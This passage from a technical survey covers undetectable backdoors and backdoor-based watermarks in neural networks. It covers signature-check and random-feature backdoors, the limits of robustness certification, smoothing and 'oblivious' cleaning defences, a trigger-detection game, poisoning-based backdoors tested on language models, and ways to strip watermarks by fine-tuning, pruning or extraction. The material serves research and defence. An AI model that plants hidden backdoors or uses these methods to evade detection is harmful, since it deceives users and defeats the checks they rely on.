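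The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to k, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. In every other direction they look like ordinary Gaussian vectors. Detecting the layers without knowing the direction of k is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. An efficient test that recognised backdoored networks would also recognise the layers, because everything after the random draw is the same for backdoored and ordinary networks. If the bank demanded it, the company could prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data, but the bank would also have to make sure that the random numbers were really random.

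This backdoor is easy to replicate, since subtracting an original input from its altered version reveals k. It is also easy to build. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) did so with standard Python libraries, using inputs with 64 entries and a key with ten non-zero entries. The first version flipped 87% of the answers, and forcing the products closer to half-integers raised the rate to at least 99.8%. The backdoored model scored 68.8% on clean data, compared with 68.4% for a model without the backdoor, and six statistical tests found no difference between them. The paper notes that passing such tests in small dimensions does not show that a cleverer detector would fail.

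A random fake key also flipped about 49% of the answers. Collins and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key, but it is also a sign that the model isn't robust. A random shift as long as the real key (2√10, or about 6.3) typically moves each cosine by about six full turns, so the new answer is unrelated to the old one. A network of this kind with no backdoor would be just as unstable. The backdoor is well hidden, but the model would fail a robustness test anyway. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a related weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out. An attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

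*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) criticises the 2022 construction for covering only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern classifiers, but supports its claims mainly with experiments.

### Can a test certify that a model is robust?

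Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying adversarial robustness. Suppose that an ideal training method always produces a robust classifier h, and that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in its output. In the resulting classifier h̃, every input has an adversarial example. Now take any efficient test T that outputs "pass" or "fail". Undetectability requires that

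| Pr[T passes h] − Pr[T passes h̃] | is negligible,

where "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the keys get longer. A test that passed the robust models and failed the backdoored ones would make this difference close to 1. So no efficient test can do that, whichever attacks or statistics it uses.

The argument applies to a test only if the backdoor is undetectable to anyone with the same access to the model as that test. The signature check is enough to rule out every test that only queries the model, whatever robust training method produced it. A test that reads the weights might detect the check. To rule out those tests too, someone would have to plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in the output of a method that produces robust models, and the random Fourier features construction doesn't do this. Goldwasser and colleagues say that their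 reasoning extends to any conceivable robust learning algorithm, which is too strong for tests that read the weights.

The argument also doesn't refute a mathematical proof that one network is stable around one picture. Some methods derive such a proof from the weights, for instance by bounding how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If the proof is sound, there is no adversarial example within the stated radius, and so no backdoor that works within it. A sound method cannot certify a network with a signature check inside, because changing a few bits can change the answer.

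If a sound and efficient method never certifies the backdoored networks, it can almost never certify the clean ones either, because otherwise it would reveal which networks have the backdoor. The method would therefore be useless for that training method. Conversely, if a training method usually produces networks that an efficient and sound procedure can certify, nobody can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in its output that works within the certified radius. A buyer who wants protection should therefore ask for a model with a checkable proof, since a long record of failed attacks can't provide that protection. A certificate from randomized smoothing protects the buyer only if the buyer adds the noise and takes the vote, because a dishonest seller could put the signature check in front of the smoothing.

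### Robust in fact, or only against outsiders

A model with a signature check isn't strictly robust, because an input that it misclassifies lies within 1/255 of every picture. It may still be robust against everyone who lacks the key, provided that the underlying classifier is. This matches Mądry and colleagues' weaker goal of a model whose adversarial examples an attacker can't easily find. Garg, Jha and colleagues had already used signatures in 2020 to separate these two kinds of robustness, but to defend a classifier rather than to plant a backdoor. In their construction, genuine inputs carry a signature that the classifier checks, which stops attackers with limited computing power from altering them.

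For a watermark, the weaker definition may be enough, because the owner has no obvious reason to attack their own customers and outsiders can't use the backdoor. But if the signing key leaks, anyone who has it can control the answers of every copy of the model by making invisible changes to the input. A customer who runs a face-recognition gate has to trust the owner never to use the key against them or lose it. The owner could reduce this risk by signing a hundred triggers and then destroying the key. The other dangerous inputs would still exist, but nobody could find them.

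### The signature check as a watermark

Ngo and colleagues also used a signature check to prove ownership. They took 100 handwritten digits from MNIST as triggers and used each picture and the secret key to compute a label. When a trigger comes with a valid signature, the check overrides the classifier and returns the computed label. The owner gives the triggers, labels and signatures to an independent auditor, who queries the suspect model.

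| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pictures | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Trigger labels returned, with valid signatures | 100% | 100% |
| Trigger labels returned, without valid signatures | 14% | 0% |

The figures in the last row are about what chance would produce. The classifier never has to learn a wrong label, so this design avoids the damage to adversarial robustness that Szyller and Asokan measured. To trace leaks, the team also gave each of 100 simulated customers a copy with its own trigger labels. Every copy matched its own labels perfectly. The best match with another customer's labels was 23% on CIFAR-10, about the highest value expected by chance among 9,900 comparisons.

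For these tests, Ngo and colleagues used Dilithium2, a lattice-based signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its signatures are 19,360 bits long, but a CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 lowest bits to hide them in. The auditor therefore has to send the signature separately, which is impossible if a thief's service accepts only pictures. ImageNet pictures have enough room, but in the attack experiments, extracting and checking the signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running the 18-layer network.

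The lattice results that Anthropic published in November 2026 don't undermine these assumptions. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new quantum attack doesn't improve on earlier ones against the unstructured lattices behind the random-features backdoor, and it is far from breaking ML-DSA, the standard based on Dilithium.

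The watermark survives fine-tuning by design, because fine-tuning changes the classifier's weights and the check is a separate program. Ngo and colleagues argue this from the construction and report no fine-tuning experiment. (For checks built into the network itself, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that further training can leave them unchanged.)

The backdoor doesn't survive model extraction, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge. A thief who can't forge signatures sees only the ordinary classifier's answers, which keeps the backdoor hidden but also means that a copy trained on those answers is the same as a copy of an unmarked model. The team suggests limiting the number of queries or giving useful answers only to users with a valid key. Without a key, accuracy fell to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet. But a customer with a key could still train a copy.

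### Could a thief with the weights cut it out?

A thief could easily remove the backdoor watermark that Ngo and colleagues built. The check and the classifier are separate blocks, and a switch chooses between their outputs. This separation protects adversarial robustness, but it also means that deleting the check and the switch leaves a classifier with the same accuracy. The thief in the team's threat model steals the model with malware or an insider's help, and would then have everything needed to do this. Adi and colleagues' triggers are harder to remove because the model uses the same weights for them and for the rest of its task.

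An owner could try to disguise the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to verify signatures from one lattice-based scheme with a four-layer network that uses sine functions, which would blend into a larger network better than ordinary program code. They couldn't prove that this disguise is undetectable. A thief might also notice that the unit signalling a valid signature never becomes active on ordinary pictures, and removing inactive units is a standard way to attack a backdoor.

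Obfuscation can hide a backdoor better by rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues thought this might make the backdoor harder to remove without ruining the classifier, but noted that the usual guarantee is too weak for white-box undetectability. It ensures only that the obfuscated versions of two programs look alike if the programs behave identically, and a backdoored classifier behaves differently from a clean one on some inputs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) overcame this limitation with additional cryptographic tools. Its method, applied to an adversarially robust network, should produce the two models that the certification argument relies on, a robust one and a backdoored one that look alike even to someone who reads the weights.

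Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the method is far from practical, and that honest models have to contain obfuscated circuits too, or the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. A thief might also be able to disable the check without finding it, by wrapping the stolen model in a program that randomises the lowest bit of every pixel. This would destroy any signature hidden in those bits without changing the model's weights.

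### An ownership proof that doesn't need a wrong answer

Bogdanov and colleagues propose a secret that works the other way round. Their key reveals pairs of different inputs for which the model gives almost exactly the same output. The first layer of the network multiplies the input by a random matrix A that has fewer rows than columns, and training leaves this matrix alone. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The owner draws a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is nearly zero. For any input x,

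A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the model can hardly distinguish x + z from x. With n inputs and m outputs in the first layer, the entries of Az are at most about √n / 2^(n/m). For a CIFAR-10 picture and m = 100, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻⁸, ignoring constant factors. The best known efficient method for finding such a vector without the key gets down to about √m, or 10.

To prove ownership, the owner reveals z, and a judge runs the model on z and on an input of all zeros. The owner passes if the two outputs are close enough. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody else can efficiently find a vector that passes, even with the model's weights. Others could present z as their own after it is revealed, so the team suggests using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the judge without revealing z.

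This design doesn't conflict with adversarial robustness. On whole-number pixel values, adding z changes each value by 1, and a robust model should give nearly the same output anyway. The proof of ownership depends on how small the difference between the outputs is, so the judge needs the model's numerical outputs and can't rely on a service that returns only labels.

The watermark is also statistically undetectable: even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage, of order √(m/n) up to logarithmic factors. In the CIFAR-10 example, √(m/n) is about 0.18, so the guarantee is loose unless the first layer compresses its input much more.

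The theorem rules out forgery but doesn't cover removal. Adding small random errors to A wouldn't be enough for a thief to remove the backdoor, because errors of about 1% of a typical entry would raise the entries of Az to only about 0.5, well below the 10 that an outsider can reach. But a thief with enough data could draw a new first layer and retrain the later ones to fit it. The design also excludes most networks now in use, because they train their first layer along with the rest.

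## Can hidden behaviour be removed without being found?

A user who can't detect a backdoor could still clean every model as a precaution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands without looking for germs. A thief could use the same cleaning to remove a watermark that relies on secret triggers, because such a watermark is also a backdoor. Głuch and colleagues point out that a user may even remove the watermark by accident, by applying randomized smoothing to make the model adversarially robust.

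### Averaging over noisy inputs

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues includes a version of smoothing for models that nobody trusts. The model h returns a number between −1 and 1, and its sign can serve as the label. Instead of taking a vote over the noisy copies, the smoothed model h̃ averages h's outputs on them. For any h, however malicious, and any two inputs x and y,

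|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × ‖x − y‖

where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise, ‖x − y‖ is the L2 distance and e√2 is about 3.8. A trigger that moves the input by much less than σ/4 therefore can't change the answer much.

Smoothing can make the model less accurate. If the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the model's average error, where d is the number of input values. This bound is too loose to be useful for photographs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, no two pictures are further apart than √d, so a true function that ranges from −1 to 1 must have an L of at least 2/√d. The bound on the added error is then at least 4σ. At σ = 0.25 it is at least 1, but even a model that always answered 0 would have an average error of no more than 1.

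However, the stability bound needs no assumptions about the data, so a user can smooth a suspect model and measure the accuracy of the result. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues cite experiments by Cohen and colleagues as a sign that the accuracy can be good enough in practice. Each answer takes many queries. By their formula, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 noisy copies, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000.

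Smoothing easily disables a signature hidden in the lowest bits of a picture. It would also interfere with the ownership proof of Bogdanov and colleagues, which requires two outputs to agree extremely closely. With 1,000 noisy copies per answer, sampling error alone can make two outputs differ by a few hundredths, so a judge would have to run the network without the noise to check the proof.

### Triggers that outlast the noise

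A key holder who knows the noise level σ can plan for it by encoding the signature with an error-correcting code, which spreads information over many places so that it can be reconstructed after damage. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that the signature would then survive the noise if the trigger's total change is much larger than σ.

Such a trigger is harder for people to notice in a larger picture, which favours the key holder. By Shannon's formula for noisy channels, sending 512 bits through noise of standard deviation σ takes an L2 change of at least about 27σ, or 6.7 at σ = 0.25. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about 31 out of 255 at every pixel value, which is easy to see. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it is only about 4 out of 255. A real code would need a somewhat larger change, and the signed message would also have to survive the noise.

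An attacker targeting one particular input doesn't need codes and can instead corrupt the model's answers on everything around that input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues observe that this defeats smoothing, because the wrong label then wins the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and that it hardly changes the model's overall accuracy. The smoothed model's answer is stable around that input, as the theorem guarantees, but it is wrong.

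An owner can protect a watermark in the same way. If the triggers are far from all ordinary pictures, the owner can train the model on heavily noised copies of each trigger, keeping its secret label, and smoothing should then leave the watermark in place. Smoothing mainly threatens watermarks whose triggers are close to ordinary pictures, which are also the ones that conflict with adversarial robustness.

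### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Further training is another way to clean a model without knowing what is in it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. The new network gives the same outputs as the old one and is about three times as large:

1. Place three copies of the network side by side and give them all the same input.
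2. Add one output unit that returns the majority of their three answers.

Gradient descent moves each weight according to its derivative, which measures how the loss changes when that weight alone changes slightly. Changing one weight in a copy affects only that copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change to one of the output unit's own weights doesn't alter the majority either. Every derivative is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged.

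The construction is artificial. The proof uses units that output only 0 or 1. A network of such units has zero derivatives almost everywhere even without the extra copies, which is why practitioners use smoother units. The theorem also covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs. Weight decay, a common loss term that pulls every weight towards zero, would still change the network. A thief with the weights would notice that training had no effect, find the three identical copies and keep one. Honest customers couldn't fine-tune the model either.

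The signature check resists training more naturally. It outputs "no" on every input without a valid signature. If its final unit stays at zero on those inputs, its weights get zero gradient while the rest of the network trains normally. Someone who can't forge a signature therefore has no training data whose gradients would change the check. This protects the check only from gradient updates, so a thief could still cut it out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor hidden in random features can survive further training.

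### Working out the answer from random queries

Smoothing fails against a corrupted neighbourhood because it queries the model only at points close to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model at random points elsewhere and calculate the answer from the results. They use random self-reduction, a computer science idea from the 1980s, which solves a particular problem by solving random problems of the same kind.

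Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, so that results wrap round to 0 on reaching n. It is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program carry out all three operations in

(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

With n = 100, x = 37, y = 85 and u = 50, the program should compute 87, then 35, then 22, which is 122 modulo 100. Each call is wrong 15% of the time, so the probability that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 45%. The result is therefore right at least 55% of the time, even if the program always fails when asked for 37 + 85 directly. The user repeats this with a new u each time and takes the majority answer, without ever finding out which inputs were bad. After 1,000 repetitions, the probability that the majority is wrong is below 1%, provided that n is large enough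 for the errors to be spread evenly.

This example relies on the errors being scattered at random. An attacker could instead corrupt only the pairs of numbers that add up to 22, which are 1% of all pairs modulo 100, and the last call would then fail every time. The methods for machine-learning models avoid this problem by making each query, taken by itself, a typical random input, so an attacker who corrupts few inputs overall can't corrupt many of the queries.

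For a true function that is close to linear, with inputs uniform over a bounded convex region such as a ball, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a random point x from the region.
2. Draw the line from the input x\* through x and pick a second point x′ on it, in such a way that x′ by itself is also uniform over the region.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x\*.
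4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

The second step rules out picking x′ evenly along the line. An n-dimensional ball has only 2⁻ⁿ of its volume within half the radius of its centre, so if x\* is at the centre, x′ must nearly always lie close to the surface.

The number of queries doesn't grow with n. The user also needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n. But both points tend to be far from x\*, so extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within δ, the model's error must be within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For n = 3,072 and δ = 0.1, that is less than two millionths. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version that uses some labelled examples magnifies errors by about n^0.9 instead of n. For polynomials of degree d, the method queries d + 1 points on a line, and errors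 can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d.

### A cleaning method that erases every mark

The third family of true functions has inputs that are all +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. The majority of three inputs, for example, is

½ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight in the sum is at least some threshold τ in size. Here τ is ½. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs are Fourier-heavy.

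An attacker who may change only a few answers can shift each weight only slightly. If the mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², every weight in the model is within τ/3 of its true value. A parity that belongs in the sum then has a weight of at least 2τ/3, and any other parity has a weight of at most τ/3. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. The user then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples.

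This cleaning produces a new model with almost the same statistical distribution whichever accurate model went in. It therefore removes every backdoor, but also every watermark, since no test could link the cleaned model to its owner. For functions of degree log n, cleaning takes polynomial time, while the known method of learning from random examples takes more than polynomial time, so stealing the model would save a thief time. However, the stolen model must be very accurate. With 100 input variables, it can be wrong on at most about one input in 360,000.

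An owner could exploit that requirement by leaving out one parity as a mark. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that their technique would not recover the missing parity. However, leaving out a parity of weight τ raises the squared error by τ², and this would reduce accuracy more than memorising a hundred triggers would.

All three results assume uniformly distributed inputs, which photographs are not. Some assumption about the task is unavoidable, because if the true labels have no pattern, the answer at one input gives no information about the answer at any other. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that in this case queries to the model help no more than random labelled examples, and cleaning the model is no easier than training a new one from scratch.

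### Spotting the trigger when it arrives

A defender could also leave the model alone and decide, for each input, whether to trust its answer. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker picks a data distribution and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from that distribution.
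3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and label random inputs with it, but has no true labels. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best probability of winning is the larger of ½ and 1 − c × ε × VC, where c is a constant and VC is the VC dimension of the class.

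In the winning strategy, the defender uses the suspect function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, where ε is the fraction of inputs that the backdoor affects. The defender then predicts the test input's label from this sample, in effect extracting a copy of the model. Each sample has about an 80% chance of containing no input that the backdoor affects. The defender repeats the process with fresh samples and rejects the test input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's label. For a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defence fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

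When computing power is limited, the same strategy works for any class that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn from random examples. Defence can also take much less computation than learning. Consider a decision tree with 1,000 leaves and uniformly random yes-or-no inputs. One input in 2³⁰ reaches a given leaf 30 questions deep, so the probability that a random input reaches depth 30 or more is below one in a million. If a backdoor affects fewer than one input in 2⁶⁰, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 30 questions deep in either the original tree or the backdoored one, and it is very unlikely to do so in the original. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches this depth, which requires evaluating the tree only once.

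If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random to anyone without its key. After seeing the trigger, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which works on every input except the trigger, to build a second program that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and the same answers everywhere else. Obfuscation hides this change, so the defender can do only negligibly better than guessing whether it was made. The theorem relies on obfuscation that is still impractical, and it rules out only a defence that works for every circuit. A defence that works for networks produced by ordinary training may still be possible.

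### Backdoors that enter through labels

Most watermarks come from ordinary training on triggers with chosen labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that nobody can use labels alone to install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but infeasible to learn, because a training procedure that installs the rule from labelled examples has learned it. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and get a detector that is about as accurate.

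Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the input. Both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a lattice problem.

The defender still has to obtain labelled triggers, and reading the weights doesn't supply them, so this theorem doesn't expose an owner who keeps the trigger set secret. A stamp that works on any picture is more vulnerable than 100 arbitrary images the model has memorised, because a thief who has seen enough stamped pictures can learn the rule. The arbitrary images follow no rule, so the thief would need to see most of them. The proof also excludes triggers that the attacker optimises against a secret key, and backdoors written directly into the weights, such as the signature check.

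### Who chooses the data, and who chooses the test input?

Some of these results seem to contradict one another, but they give the attacker different choices and ask the defender for different things.

| | Who chooses the data and true function | Who chooses the test input | What the defender must deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Nature, within a known family | Attacker | Answers that are accurate on average and essentially independent of the attacker |
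| Christiano and colleagues | Attacker, within a known class | Chance | A verdict on whether this input is the trigger |
| Głuch and colleagues | Nature | Attacker | Accurate answers on the batch, or an alarm |

Christiano and colleagues show why their trigger has to be random. The class of functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else has a VC dimension of only 1. If the attacker could choose both functions from this class after seeing x\*, the original could return 1 at x\* and the backdoored function could return 1 at some other random point. In both versions of the game, the defender would see a function that returns 1 somewhere and a test input where it returns 0, and could only guess which version it was playing.

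Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the test input and still prove that defence is possible, because they don't require the defender to give the true answer at that input. For the same class of functions, a defender could answer 0 everywhere. This answer is wrong at the one special input, but it is almost perfectly accurate on average, and the attacker can't influence it.

This weaker goal is close to what a thief needs. The owner chooses the triggers deliberately, as the attacker does in Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' setting. The thief doesn't care about the correct answer to a trigger, and only needs the stolen model to work on ordinary inputs and avoid being identified by the owner's test. A user who fears a backdoor may need more, since an answer free of the attacker's influence can still be wrong on an input the user cares about.

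## Do watermarks in a model survive fine-tuning, pruning and copying?

The cleaning methods with proofs rely on assumptions about the data that photographs and text don't satisfy, so a thief is more likely to use ordinary engineering tools. A 2022 survey by Lukas and colleagues found that existing watermarks for image classifiers were vulnerable to such tools. The survey divided removal attacks into model modification, model extraction and input preprocessing. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same categories.

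In model modification, the attacker starts with the stolen weights. During fine-tuning, the triggers are no longer in the training set, so the loss doesn't include the model's errors on them, and the weights can drift from the values that produced the secret labels. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero or removes neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, and some of these weights or neurons may be needed only for the triggers.

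In model extraction, the watermark can reach the copy only through the original's answers, and the thief's queries are unlikely to include a trigger. In input preprocessing, the thief leaves the weights unchanged but blurs, crops or compresses every query before the model receives it, hoping to spoil the triggers without losing much accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Early tests made watermarks look more durable than they were. Gan and colleagues point out that researchers had tested many supposedly resistant schemes only with small learning rates, so each step of fine-tuning changed the weights very little. Fine-tuning at a moderate rate easily erases these watermarks.

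### Five schemes under the same tests

*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* compared five schemes on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer. The schemes were Adi and colleagues' original method, the entangled watermark, ROWBACK (which trains different layers in turn to spread the mark through the network), and two that prepare the mark for changes in the weights. Each network was trained on 70% of the training pictures and 200 triggers, and the remaining 30% was kept for fine-tuning. The triggers were pictures with added noise, pictures with added text, adversarial examples, or unrelated photographs of house numbers.

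All five marks weakened during fine-tuning, and none was consistently the most durable. Triggers that shared a single label usually lasted longer than triggers with several labels. But a shared label is weaker evidence of ownership, because the binomial calculation assumes random labels, and an unmarked model may happen to favour one class for a family of strange pictures. In *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an unmarked CIFAR-10 classifier gave the target label to 18.6% of unrelated pictures, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

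A low score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that the mark has gone. When *Persistence* retrained the fine-tuned models on the owner's original pictures, without any triggers, some marks returned, in the best cases to 100%. *Persistence* explains that fine-tuning had moved the weights only a short way, and that the original data pulled them back towards values that also fitted the triggers. Marks that used unrelated photographs as triggers recovered most reliably, while those based on added text sometimes weakened further. An owner could use this in a dispute only if the thief's service let customers fine-tune the model, or if a neutral party did the retraining.

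The watermarks survived extraction less well. The thief in this test knew the network's design, had the owner's ordinary training pictures, and saw only the labels that the marked model gave those pictures. The table shows the percentage of triggers to which a copy of the convolutional network still gave the secret label.

| Triggers | Adi and colleagues | ROWBACK | Smoothed weights | Entangled | Worst-case weights |
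|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with added noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65.5 | 0 |
| Pictures with added text | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18.0 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 69.0 | 40.5 |
| Adversarial examples | 19.5 | 26.0 | 14.0 | 65.0 | 12.5 |

The entangled watermark did best, but the marked network classified about 82% of test pictures correctly, compared with 88% for an unmarked one. It was also the most vulnerable of the four schemes that Zhu and colleagues attacked with small alterations. The 18% for Adi and colleagues' method may be no better than an unmarked model's score.

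The network's design affected whether watermarks survived as much as the watermarking scheme did. With the vision transformer, the worst-case method kept 96.5% of the unrelated triggers and 73.5% of the adversarial ones, but only 7.5% of those with added text. Retraining on the original pictures didn't restore any watermarks in the copies, whose weights had never been close to those of the owner's model.

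### Training against the worst nearby weights

Gan and colleagues treated a model's weights as a point in space and examined the models near a watermarked one. Fine-tuning removed most of a mark by moving this point 14% of its distance from the origin. In the direction that harmed the mark most, moving it 3% nearly erased the mark while the model remained accurate. Because many accurate models without the mark lie close by, a thief doesn't need a precise method to remove it.

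Their remedy is to find such a model during training and teach it the triggers again:

min over θ of [ L(θ, ordinary data) + α × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖ of L(θ + δ, triggers) ]

The formula has the same structure as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, but δ changes the weights instead of the picture, and α sets how much the mark matters relative to the ordinary task. Training first moves the weights one step of relative length ε, usually 2%, in the direction that most raises the loss on the triggers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the mark would survive that step.

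At first, this made the mark weaker. The networks rescale their internal signals using averages over the current batch of pictures, and a batch of triggers has different averages from the ordinary pictures that a thief uses. The training conditions therefore didn't match those of a real attack. The method worked when the team computed the averages from ordinary pictures.

The next table shows how many percentage points each mark lost on average across the same six removal methods that Gan and colleagues used in their test of adversarial training. The marks started at 95% or more. The ImageNet test used 100 of the dataset's classes.

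| Dataset and triggers | Plain training | Smoothed weights | Worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, added text | 59.2 | 68.4 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, added noise | 85.5 | 97.8 | 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, unrelated photographs | 75.5 | 91.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet, added text | 78.2 | 94.3 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet, added noise | 88.2 | 91.5 | 65.5 |
| ImageNet, unrelated photographs | 51.1 | 70.3 | 7.4 |

For triggers with added text, the method lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on ImageNet. An attack that reconstructs the trigger cut the noise mark on CIFAR-10 to 3%, but it barely affected the mark that used unrelated photographs, which have no common pattern to reconstruct.

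Gan and colleagues acknowledge that a real thief need not stay close to the original weights as long as the model remains accurate. Their defence covers the easiest removals, but a thief with more data can go further. The *Persistence* comparison supports this caution because the worst-case mark also weakened there, although it held up well on the transformer at the smallest learning rate.

### A guarantee within a radius

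Worst-case training doesn't guarantee that a watermark survives, because its single step may miss the most harmful change. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues proposed a watermark with a guarantee, using randomized smoothing on the weights. The owner trains the watermark while adding Gaussian noise to the weights. To check a suspect model, a judge repeatedly adds noise to its weights and tests the triggers on each noisy copy.

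The mathematics is the same as for noisy pictures. Suppose that a noisy copy of the marked model passes the trigger test with probability p, and a thief then moves the weights by a distance R. The probability that a noisy copy passes is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. With p = 0.99, most noisy copies must pass as long as R is below about 2.3σ. However, an 18-layer network of the usual kind has about 11 million weights, so the noise itself typically has a length of about 3,300σ. The mark can tolerate random changes of that length, but the guarantee against a deliberately chosen change covers less than a thousandth of it.

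Using the guarantee also requires the suspect model's weights, which a thief who runs a prediction service won't hand over. Gan and colleagues therefore tested the noisy training with ordinary queries. On both datasets, models trained this way lost more of the watermark than models with plain training. The result is consistent with the theorem, because they didn't use the certified test and fine-tuning can move the weights far beyond the certified radius.

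Worst-case training and smoothing both aim for stability when the weights change, which doesn't make a model adversarially robust. One of the watermarks that made Zhu and colleagues' models easy to fool with small changes to their inputs had been trained with random noise in the weights. Conversely, adversarial training didn't consistently protect Gan and colleagues' plain watermark from removal.

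### Triggers made from ordinary pictures

Researchers disagree about how far triggers should be from ordinary data. Choi and colleagues favour noise-like images, which are far from it, because they argue that fine-tuning and pruning for the ordinary task disturb the model's behaviour less on such inputs. They generate each trigger by applying a one-way function to the previous one, so that a false accuser can't search freely for convenient triggers. Yang and colleagues argue in *DeepTracer* that a trigger far from ordinary data activates separate parts of the network, which a copy never learns because the thief's queries don't activate them.

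The two arguments concern different attacks, so both could be right, but the evidence is mixed. In the *Persistence* comparison, watermarks made from unrelated photographs transferred to copies more often than those made from pictures with added text, even though the pictures with text look much more like ordinary data. A picture of a dog with a word on it still looks like a dog, and the copy learns to recognise dogs from the thief's queries. Resembling ordinary data helps a watermark transfer only if the copy also learns the secret label while learning the ordinary task.

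DeepTracer tries to arrange this. The owner picks four classes that together cover the range of the task, shrinks one picture from each, and tiles them into a single image. The secret label is the class to which an unmarked model assigns the lowest probability. Training then pulls the network's outputs for these composites towards its outputs for real members of that class. The owner next extracts a practice copy of the model, discards any triggers that also get the secret label from an unmarked model, and keeps the 2,000 that work most reliably on the copy. To count as stolen, a suspect model must give the secret label to more than 20% of these triggers. In the team's tests, CIFAR-10 models without this watermark, including some with similar watermarks of their own, averaged at most 7.6%.

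When a thief queried the marked CIFAR-10 model with pictures from the same dataset, the copy classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly and gave the secret label on 83.5% of the triggers. A copy with a much deeper network was equally accurate, but its trigger score fell to 42.3%. Direct changes to the marked model weakened the mark less. The harshest form of fine-tuning left 56.7% of the mark on CIFAR-100, and pruning removed it only after the model had become useless. The mark also survived adversarial training during extraction, but this training may have had little effect, since accuracy on untouched pictures stayed near 75% at every budget from 0.01 to 1.0.

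Some of the other results are less impressive than they look. On ImageNet, copies gave the secret label on more than 99% of triggers. But they classified only about 19% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 57% to 64% for the originals, so few thieves would want them.

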